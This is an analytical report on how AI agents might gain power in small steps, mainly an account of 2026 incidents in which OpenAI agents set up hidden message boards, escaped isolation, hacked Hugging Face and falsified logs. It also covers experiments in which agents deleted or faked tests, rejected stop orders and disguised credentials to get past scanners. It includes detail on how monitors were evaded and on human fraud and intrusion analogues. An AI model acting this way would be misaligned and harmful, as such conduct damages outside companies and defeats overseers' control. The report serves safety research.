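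The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate of power-seeking. Before the human corrections, the judge flagged 7 tasks out of 700 when agents faced only the threat, compared with 14 when they faced neither the threat nor the warning, and 15 in each of the other two conditions. These numbers are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking, but they don't suggest that it made these models take more access. Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat when its pass rate was just below 70 per cent, by going back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and it openly explained why.

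To check the judge, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with explicit instructions to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and ignore termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that it can recognise power-seeking when an agent is trying hard, but an agent quietly taking a little extra access would be harder to spot. The human reviewers agreed with all the innocent verdicts they examined, and the researchers assumed the rest were right. If the judge had missed a case in 1 per cent of the 2,749 tasks it passed, there would be about 27 more to add to the 40.

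The researchers told the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice. That is reasonable for avoiding false alarms, since human administrators do it all the time. But people also often overrun a 100-hour budget by three hours, and the incremental route to power begins with overruns like that. The low rates are therefore good evidence that these models rarely make blatant grabs for power during ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about small excesses.

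### Hard tasks and agents that won't give up

The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Some of the difference may be due to Gemini's confusion, which probably got worse in long tasks. But GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, while several other models didn't.

Some models also cheated on tasks they couldn't do. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the test script. GPT-5 Mini failed to build a database program, so it read the test file and made a fake program that gave the expected answers. The GPT-5 Mini case is the closest the experiment comes to combining the two halves of the incremental route, because the agent learned how a check worked and used that knowledge to get past it. But it did so to finish its assigned task, and it had no further use for the trick.

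Grok 4 Fast behaved best mainly because it gave up early, usually after four or five turns on a hard task. It never looked at the test files. But it completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks in any condition, while GPT-5.2 reached 75 per cent. A company would probably prefer GPT-5.2 because it finishes more work, and might not notice that some of the extra work was fake. Christiano worries about this kind of selection on a larger scale.

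Partway through the task, the researchers also sent the agent a security alert ordering it to stop. The alert included a code from the agent's original instructions. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Opus said that the message looked like an attempt to trick it, since it came through the user channel and anyone who had seen the instructions could have copied the code. That suspicion is not unreasonable for an agent that may face real attackers, but a company would be in trouble if its agents treated a genuine order to stop as a trick, whatever their motives. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking.

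### Tests that invite the behaviour

The rates go up when researchers build the temptation into the scenario. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict how models would behave in dangerous situations from a set of simpler tests. They gave 13 models 29 kinds of test and combined the results into three scores between 0 and 1: one for misaligned motives (*M*), one for the ability to cause harm (*C*) and one for the ability to escape monitoring (*E*). The overall score is

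*M* × *C* × *E*.

Multiplying the three factors reflects the idea that a system is dangerous only if it has all of them. A model that tends strongly to seek power but has no skill gets a low score. The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, but they aren't probabilities. For comparison, a model with 0.5 on each factor would score 0.125.

Power-seeking is one of five motives in the framework. The researchers measured it by asking models multiple-choice questions about situations involving power and having them plan tasks under increasing pressure. Plans scored higher if they gathered resources early and with little prompting. Scores varied considerably between models, and most were middling. Because the tests measure answers and plans rather than actions, this evidence has the same limits as GPT-4o's refusal in Thorstad's cancer example. The motive score also counts some behaviour that seems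 harmless or even helpful. Under "curiosity", for example, a model scores higher if it asks what an ambiguous question means.

Huang and colleagues then put the models into 20 simulated scenarios, with 20 variations of each. One scenario tests whether the agent will use up the 60 requests a minute that a shared service accepts, leaving none for another program. A run counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and an AI monitor didn't catch it. Across the 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the scores account for about a third of the variation in failure rates. The models were much better at recognising monitoring than at interfering with it.

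The failure rates don't show how often a model would do these things unprompted, because the scenarios strongly encourage them. In one, an agent has to train a classifier on a machine that is almost out of memory. Its instructions describe shutting down rivals as a common way to compete for shared resources, and require it to justify whatever it does. Gemini 3 Pro killed the other programs. In another, a security agent has instructions to keep a hidden copy of some malware, but the user asks it to delete the sample, so the Qwen model that kept a copy was following one of its two instructions.

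These scenarios can show how much persuasion a model needs and whether it has the skill to carry out the act. Researchers can also use them to test remedies. One of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32 per cent of cases. Extra training against its worst tendencies reduced this to 25 per cent, and a monitor with information about the model's strengths brought it down to 22 per cent. So a developer that has identified a problem can reduce it, though most of the failures remained in this case.

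*SysAdmin* and the framework measure different things, so their very different results shouldn't be treated as a range for the true rate of power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues gave agents an opportunity without telling them to take it, while Huang and colleagues often told them to, or came close to doing so. An AI on the incremental route would have to take opportunities that nobody had suggested, so the first kind of test is closer to that situation, though it produces far fewer cases to study.

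Neither kind of experiment shows what the newest models would do. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed this test with the attack on Hugging Face in mind and ran it on its own models, so Astra might behave differently in someone else's test.

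A model may also do well because it recognised the test. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, put 11 models through scenarios that gave them reasons to deceive or cheat, and detected such behaviour in 14 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better, but the researchers suggest this could be partly because newer models are better at telling when they are being evaluated. Azarm and colleagues looked for signs that their agents suspected a test in the agents' written reasoning, which would catch an agent only if it wrote the suspicion down.

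### Fast answers, cheap failures and no opponent

Most of these experiments make learning easier than it would be for an AI trying to gain power in secret. A player in ARC-AGI-3 sees the result of every move immediately, and an agent in *SysAdmin* gets its test results as it works. But an agent that takes three extra hours of computing time may get no response, and then it can't tell whether the company has missed the overrun or started an investigation.

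Failure also has minor consequences in these experiments. A player who loses a level can try it again, and some of the games have an undo button. The worst outcome for an agent in Vending-Bench is bankruptcy. None of these agents faced the risk that a mistake in one run would lead someone to look through the records of the previous fifty runs.

This may not be a serious flaw for the first few steps of the incremental route, since a scheduler's rejections are almost as clear as a game's and do the agent little harm. The experiments become less informative as the steps get larger and mistakes have worse consequences.

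The experiments also mostly lack an opponent who learns. The guards in the maze game follow patterns that Astra could model. A security team that found a program predicting its patrols would change them. Huang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave their monitor information about the model's strengths, but people made that change between runs, and the agent had no chance to adapt to it.

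Ten short tasks may also be too few for an agent to gradually take more access, as Azarm and colleagues acknowledge, even though the *SysAdmin* sessions let agents store tools and use what they had learned in later tasks. Every agent also got the same tasks in the same order, which would make it hard to tell whether an increase in access towards the end came from learning or from harder tasks.

A better experiment would give agents a computing budget, a lasting memory and an instruction to take as much extra time as they could without being caught, while a security team improved its checks after each discovery. Because the agents would be told to take extra time, the experiment couldn't show whether they want it. But it could estimate how fast they learn to take it, which the simple model of exposure leaves out. Suppose that 100 agents each take 100 steps, with a 5 per cent risk of discovery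 on the first step, and continue after every discovery. The security team could expect about 500 discoveries if the agents learn nothing, 93 if they learn at a rate of ½ and 26 if they learn at a rate of 1, so it would be easy to tell these cases apart.

The researchers could run the same experiment with agents whose memory they erase after each job. If those agents did nearly as well, lessons carried from job to job would matter less than the incremental reply assumes. The researchers would also need to guard the records, because a successful agent's notes on avoiding a security team would be useful for training the next agent.

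## AI incidents in 2026: what the agents learned and when they were noticed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran something close to this experiment. Its agents had a shared memory, plenty of time and a strong reason to get round the checks on them, and its staff tightened the defences partway through. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain computing time or power. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

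### Two months of small steps

The incidents began with impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files from the internet, which it couldn't access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others soon found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

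The agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and by 26 May they had reached the internet through a flaw in it, partly thanks to information posted there. On 26 June, they used another flaw to gain administrator rights, and one agent created an account that would outlast its session. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm because agents were scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. They also saw the message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. It continued until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and only the investigation that followed uncovered the administrator access.

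OpenAI then took the compromised service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and started a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

In May, agents took 18 days to reach the open internet after their first known attempt. In July, they took about one day, against tighter defences. The comparison is very rough, because the July runs involved tens of thousands of agents with hacking tasks, which would probably have been faster anyway. But while the first message board existed, OpenAI was also training the internal research model that did most of the work in July. If the model learned to create message boards then, erasing the messages couldn't remove that tendency. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to create improvised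 message boards since at least May. The investigators did not study how training had produced this tendency, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board in late May, but the company says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

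ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's July tests, the agents given these impossible tasks were usually the ones that looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in complete isolation, but on the evening of 8 July one of them posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model, and most or all of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

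Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its "flags", the data an agent submits to prove it has broken in. Any agent could then calculate the right flag without breaking in. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. From then on, they put most of their effort into getting past that check.

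The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files. By the afternoon, another agent could run its own commands on the servers.

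Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined in. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. They found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

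Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. As far as the investigators could tell, the attack had revealed little or nothing about how to fool the scorer.

### Learning from another agent's failure

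An agent taking ExploitGym can't normally learn from its own submission, because submitting ends the run. But the agents found that, before submitting, they could set up a script that would send information to the message board when the scorer examined their files. The submitting agent's run would be over by then, but the others could read what the script sent.

The first attempts set off false alarms, and the agents responsible apologised to the board. A few scripts then showed that the real scorer could trigger them, and on 11 July one script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used that part of the command to target their own scripts more precisely.

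Some experiments required an agent to sabotage its own task. For example, an agent might deliberately crash the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version that the group had prepared. If the system didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail. One coordinating agent assigned "recruiters" to find volunteers with little of their budget left. One reluctant volunteer promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds, and the volunteer apparently agreed to go ahead.

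This is a serious problem for the one-shot premise, because the group could learn from an attempt even when it was the agent's last. When one agent tried to force its computing environment to reset and never came back, the others took about ten minutes to conclude that none of them should try it again.

But these failures did little harm to the group, because nobody at OpenAI was reading the message board at the time. An agent that crashed its own target lost a test score and alerted no one. By contrast, if one copy of an AI tried and failed to disable a city's power supply, people in the city would learn something from the attempt, as would the other copies.

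The agents also preserved their knowledge beyond individual runs. When the agent that started the main board was running low on budget, it gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more time. The new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. After 13 July, another wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a message-signing scheme that earlier agents had invented to prevent impersonation.

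The agents wrote in shorthand but made little effort to disguise their meaning, and OpenAI later gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the board. Such an archive would be a serious liability for an AI that wanted to stay hidden.

### Planning around a check that wasn't there

The agents' most important mistake about the scorer was believing that it ran a check they had read about in the research paper on ExploitGym. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night, but they spent days on elaborate tampering to fool the check and broke into another company.

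The agents had no easy way to discover the mistake. They couldn't see their own scores, and the scripts that reported back did not show whether a submission had passed. They also discouraged the obvious experiment by warning newcomers not to look at their calculated flags. They called any agent that had seen its flag "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would detect this. Sharing notes made the error worse, since each new agent inherited the false belief along with the accurate information.

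The agents made similar mistakes about the resets that occasionally interrupted their work. After a handful of resets, some agents blamed a shortage of memory, until others reported resets without one. One agent said the resets were periodic and predicted the next one, which didn't come. Another persuaded others to hurry their plans because it expected a wave of resets, which didn't come either. Eventually one agent built an automatic log to record when resets happened.

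The agents learned quickly when results came back within minutes and another agent could repeat the test, as with a method of breaking into a server. They were much worse at learning about rare events and the process that would finally judge them. An AI preparing for a takeover would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

The agents overestimated the oversight they were under, but this isn't reassuring. They responded by looking for more powerful ways to interfere, where another AI that believed it was being watched might have given up. Their false belief about a harmless scorer led them to attack a real company.

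### Hiding from the scorer

Many agents tried to falsify the records of their actions. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in doing so, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around half. The agents began by adding false text to a command's output, and within about two days they were making the record show a different command from the one that ran.

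Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the records. All of these were small, obvious tests. The agents also tried to change their earlier entries, but the investigators saw no sign that they succeeded.

Almost all of this was aimed at the automated scorer. The agents often thought about getting past automated security checks that blocked their next move, but seldom about avoiding people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious changes bland, misleading descriptions.

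OpenAI discovered suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the escape on 8 July. These agents were extremely noisy, so we can't use those 11 days to estimate how long a careful AI could hide. A quieter group might have gone unnoticed for longer, but it couldn't have sent 70,000 messages and would have had far fewer volunteers for its experiments. The agents learned quickly partly because they weren't trying to avoid human attention.

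A search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to tell a human what was happening, though three to six considered it. A few showed some restraint. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Cotra's pathway to takeover depends on recruits that keep quiet, and the agents in July found them easily. One of OpenAI's researchers said the company had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which may be part of the reason.

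### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the events of May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the agents they used were lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

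OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, but the investigators say the account notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not test the internal research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable because they come largely from the message board itself, and the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to check that they had the transcripts behind them. The finding that the agents rarely thought about hiding from people is weaker because it depends on AI readers interpreting what the agents wrote down, and those readers could have missed a few serious exceptions.

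### A model that kept trying when blocked

OpenAI had seen similar persistence in a model it was using internally for long research tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how this model responded to restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software that confined it, found one, and submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

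In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It explained what it was doing both to the user and in its private reasoning. The model had learned from a single refusal what the scanner checked for, and it used that knowledge within the same task.

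After incidents like these, OpenAI paused the model. OpenAI had been judging each action on its own, but a series of acceptable actions could still lead to a result that nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence, accumulates evidence about the agent's apparent intentions, and can pause the session. OpenAI had also found that models got worse at remembering their instructions over long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore have happened because the model forgot its instructions, not because it defied them.

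OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The result is encouraging, but the test was not hard, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such incidents. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other computers without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. It did little harm, but an agent that wanted more access would probably start the same way.

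The monitor also follows one session at a time. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of sessions, many of which contained only a small part of the work. A company would need to compare sessions to recognise such a plan.

### How close this came to a rogue deployment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published two months before the attack, judged that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. It also found that agents often broke their constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, and that they had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Both weaknesses were obvious in July, when the agents cheated because their tasks were impossible and, through poor judgement, fought a scorer that did not exist.

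The attack fell short of a full rogue deployment. The agents ran commands on other organisations' computers without permission, but their models ran on OpenAI's computers, in sessions that OpenAI had started. When many of those sessions ended on 12 July, the attack lost all its main coordinators. It would have been much harder to stop if the agents had been able to keep their models running elsewhere.

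According to OpenAI, some of the agents had administrator rights on a group of its own computers by 19 July, before it stopped them. This access could have given them new ways to alter records or interfere with oversight, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the agents used it.

### How long people took to notice

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents by 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says it found suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face about replacing some exposed credentials and concluded that its agents were probably behind the attack. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked.

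The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The two accounts disagree about how much OpenAI had worked out by itself, but in both, the victim had stopped the attack about a week before OpenAI realised that it was responsible.

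Several other cases became known in the following months. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) describes some of them, including one in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages.

| Incident | Start | Who noticed, and when | Public disclosure |
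|---|---|---|---|
| First message board in Artifactory | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | 5 August, by OpenAI |
| Attempts to hack a Canadian government archive | 28 May | Transluce, an AI research lab, by 28 September | 28 September, by Transluce |
| Administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July; an alarm on 27 June had led staff only to the message board and network scanning | 5 August, by OpenAI |
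| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 July (escape), 11 July (break-in) | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic, by 9 October | 9 October, by Anthropic |
| An agent escapes and reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, within minutes, but the run continued for two hours | Alleged in California's complaint, 16 November |

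Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled other activity it had attributed to the company's agents. The details of the September escape come from California's complaint, as IBTimes UK reports it, and no court has tested them.

The delays range from minutes to four months, and noticing an incident often didn't end it. In June, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to the message board, but they let the run continue and found the administrator access only after the service crashed a week later. In September, the alarm came within minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically, and human reviewers took two hours to intervene. People sometimes took longer to act on an incident after noticing it than they had taken to notice it, whereas in the simple model of exposure, noticing and acting were one event.

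An AI may resist even after people intervene. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. In a review published on 23 October, Anthropic found that the model was very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after it was told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

The table can't show the typical time to detection, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time California sued, but had told the state's investigators about more than 80. These were the company's own reports of losing control during testing, not successful attacks. At least two-thirds of the cases known to OpenAI are missing from the public record, and nobody can count the ones it missed.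 KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI company has identified the same challenge. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have been.

OpenAI could probably have noticed the July attack much sooner. It claims in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company had switched some of these off to measure what the models could do, and it admitted, according to KPBS, that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The delay is therefore weak evidence that such activity is hard to detect, and better evidence that a company may not look for it.

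### A warning shot or a test gone wrong

Cotra regards the attack as a major warning shot. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another, organised themselves and attacked an outside company, and none of them told a human. Those are some of the abilities her pathway to takeover requires at the start. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot".

Others emphasise that the agents were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI said they had no malicious intent, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The later investigation largely supports this view of their aims. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The coordinating agent that had inherited the board's notes apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when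 it found no connection to the test.

But at least some of the agents knew what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had decided it was allowed. One acknowledged that hacking an outside company was out of scope, then reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Before these findings, Fortune had suggested in July that the agents may not have thought of their work as cheating.

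In its complaint, California blames the company, dismissing talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calling the attack an entirely foreseeable result of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped from the lab and spread across the early internet in 1988. Poor oversight explains why the attack lasted as long as it did, but the agents' behaviour is no less worrying, since a company with better security would still have had agents that were willing to do this.

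The most important fact for the incremental route is that the agents' access grew over two months, although none of them seems to have planned it. Each new batch of agents had its own impossible tasks, which gave it a reason to use whatever it found. A group of AIs can apparently build on earlier gains even if none of them wants anything beyond the current job.

The agents' narrow aim also limited what they did with their access. One agent found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but decided not to because doing so was ethically risky and outside the task. Agents seeking power would have had a reason to keep their access for later, but the investigators describe no plan to do so. The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can learn from one another's failures, but it does little to show that they would use those lessons to take control.

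It also complicates the premise that humans punish failure. OpenAI deactivated the internal research model that led the attack, so that model will not get another try unless OpenAI restores it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, remained in public use with its normal safeguards. OpenAI also tightened its security, but this did not prevent the September escape.

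## Fraud, intrusions and political power gained in small steps

The AI incidents cover only a few months, and the agents involved were trying to pass tests. People have been using small steps for much longer to gain money, access, territory and sometimes control of a whole country. Their experience gives some idea of how often the method works, how long others take to notice, and what stops it, but we can't learn from it what an AI would want.

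### Employees who steal from their employers

An employee who steals a little at a time is probably the closest human counterpart to an agent that overruns its computing budget. Both have legitimate access and take slightly more than they should. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has studied such cases since the 1990s. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

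The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected, and the median loss was $104,000. A third of the frauds ended within six months, while 5 per cent went on for more than five years. The table gives the median loss ACFE found for each duration range. The last column gives a rough monthly loss, calculated by dividing the median loss by the midpoint of the range.

| Duration of the fraud | Median loss | Rough loss per month |
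|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 7–12 months | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | $250,000 | $8,000 |
| 37–48 months | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| Over 60 months | $1,115,000 | At most $19,000 |

Among frauds lasting up to four years, the longer ones did not cost far more per month than the shorter ones, as they should have if practice made people much better at stealing. The longest frauds did cost more per month, but this may be because more senior people committed them. Owners and executives kept their frauds going for a median of 23 months and took about $20,700 a month, compared with 8 months and $6,300 for ordinary employees. So most of these people seem to have kept stealing without getting much better at it. Practice may still have made them better at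 hiding the theft, which can't be determined from the losses.

Fraud by employees with more than ten years' service caused a median loss of $200,000, four times the median for employees in their first year. Long-serving employees may know the company's checks better, or they may control more money. An AI that gets more responsibility every year could gain both advantages.

All but 11 per cent of the cases involved an attempt at concealment, most often by forging paper documents. But forging documents doesn't prevent colleagues from reporting a fraud, and tips uncovered 43 per cent of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common means of detection. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers or people who gave no name. Organisations with a formal way to report fraud detected it after a median of 11 months,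 compared with 17 months for those without one.

Fraudsters who worked in groups weren't caught any sooner than those who worked alone. Frauds by three or more people cost a median of $324,000, almost six times as much as frauds by one person, but both lasted a median of 12 months. This is surprising, since each extra person might talk. One possible reason is that a group can include the person who is supposed to check the others' work. In the simple model of exposure, every additional AI made discovery more likely, but the AIs in that model acted independently and didn't cover for one another.

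Discovery usually ends the scheme. Employers dismissed 68 per cent of the perpetrators, and 80 per cent of the victim organisations changed their controls afterwards. This fits the rehearsal objection's claim that humans punish failure. The median time to catch a fraud fell from 18 months in ACFE's 2016 edition to 12 months in the 2022 edition, but it hasn't fallen since.

### Intruders who stay inside computer networks

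Someone who breaks into a company's network has to gain access that an employee already has, often in stages. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. The median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Fixed Intel puts the figure for 2015 at 146 days, so defenders have apparently become much faster at detecting intrusions.

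But the median combines intruders with very different aims. A criminal group that locks a company's files and demands a ransom has to reveal itself to get paid, while spies can stay hidden. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who typically use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. That is almost nine times the overall median, and these patient intruders are a better comparison for an AI that wants to accumulate power.

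Kutscher reports that some intrusions have lasted much longer, nearly 400 days. The intruders planted a program called BRICKSTORM on devices at the edge of a network, such as those that let employees connect from home. These devices can't run the usual security software, and the program can survive a restart. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the program, they may have no record of how the intruders got in. In the simple model, deleting records after about 90 days more than doubled the agent's chance of going unnoticed for a year.

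In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and several partner agencies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state. The group had kept access to some American infrastructure companies' networks for at least five years. It mostly used stolen accounts and the administrative tools already on the machines, which made its activity look like ordinary maintenance. In some cases, it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war.

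Volt Typhoon is the human case most like the incremental route, because the group quietly gathered access for an attack it hadn't yet attempted. According to the advisory, it kept learning about its victims' networks after it got in. But five years of avoiding attention would have taught it little about how the United States would respond to an attack on its power or water supply. The group also lost the element of surprise when the agencies published the advisory, before any publicly known attempt to use this access for disruption.

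Intruders as a whole have clearly improved. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group, which then did the serious damage. In 2025, the handover typically took 22 seconds, because the first group often installed the second group's tools during the break-in. As filters got better at stopping fraudulent emails, attackers turned to telephone calls. Criminals can learn in this way from a group that failed, even if the police catch it, much as OpenAI's agents learned from runs that had ended.

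Defenders also improved. Companies discovered 52 per cent of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2024. According to an article on longform.social, this matters because intrusions that the victim found had lasted a median of nine days, compared with 25 days when an outsider reported them. So practice hasn't given either side a lasting advantage, but the patient intruders are doing better than the median suggests.

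### Small seizures of territory

Fraud and intrusion rarely give anyone control over the victim. Territorial disputes come closer, because a state that gains enough ground can leave its rival unable to resist.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how small steps can get around a threat of punishment in *Arms and Influence* (1966), with the example of a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which isn't quite going in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then starts to wade. Eventually his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling called these "salami tactics", because the child takes the forbidden thing in thin slices, each too small to justify the punishment his parents had threatened for the whole.

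*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on international expansion, distinguishes this method from a single land grab. Both involve a fait accompli, in which a state changes the situation without its rival's consent and leaves the rival to accept the change or try to reverse it. The state might widen a patrol route, build fortifications or occupy territory. With salami tactics, each gain could lead to further ones, so a rival has to worry about the whole series even if it doesn't care much about any single gain.

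States have gained territory by fait accompli, seizing it and leaving the victim to decide whether to fight, much more often than through threats. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) summarises a study by the political scientist Dan Altman, who counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 transfers of territory produced by threats. Altman was comparing ways in which states gained territory, and they didn't always keep what they seized, so these counts don't give a success rate. But they suggest that seizing something small works better than demanding it.

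Most of these seizures were not part of a larger plan, though. New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* describes Altman's 2026 book, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. He found that the motives often involved a country's image, its domestic politics or the ambitions of its military officers. His counts are therefore good evidence about single steps but weaker evidence about long series of them.

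Small territorial seizures provide little evidence of practice. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) explains that before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. States in general may have learned that small seizures are safer, but seizing one island doesn't make a government practised at seizing others.

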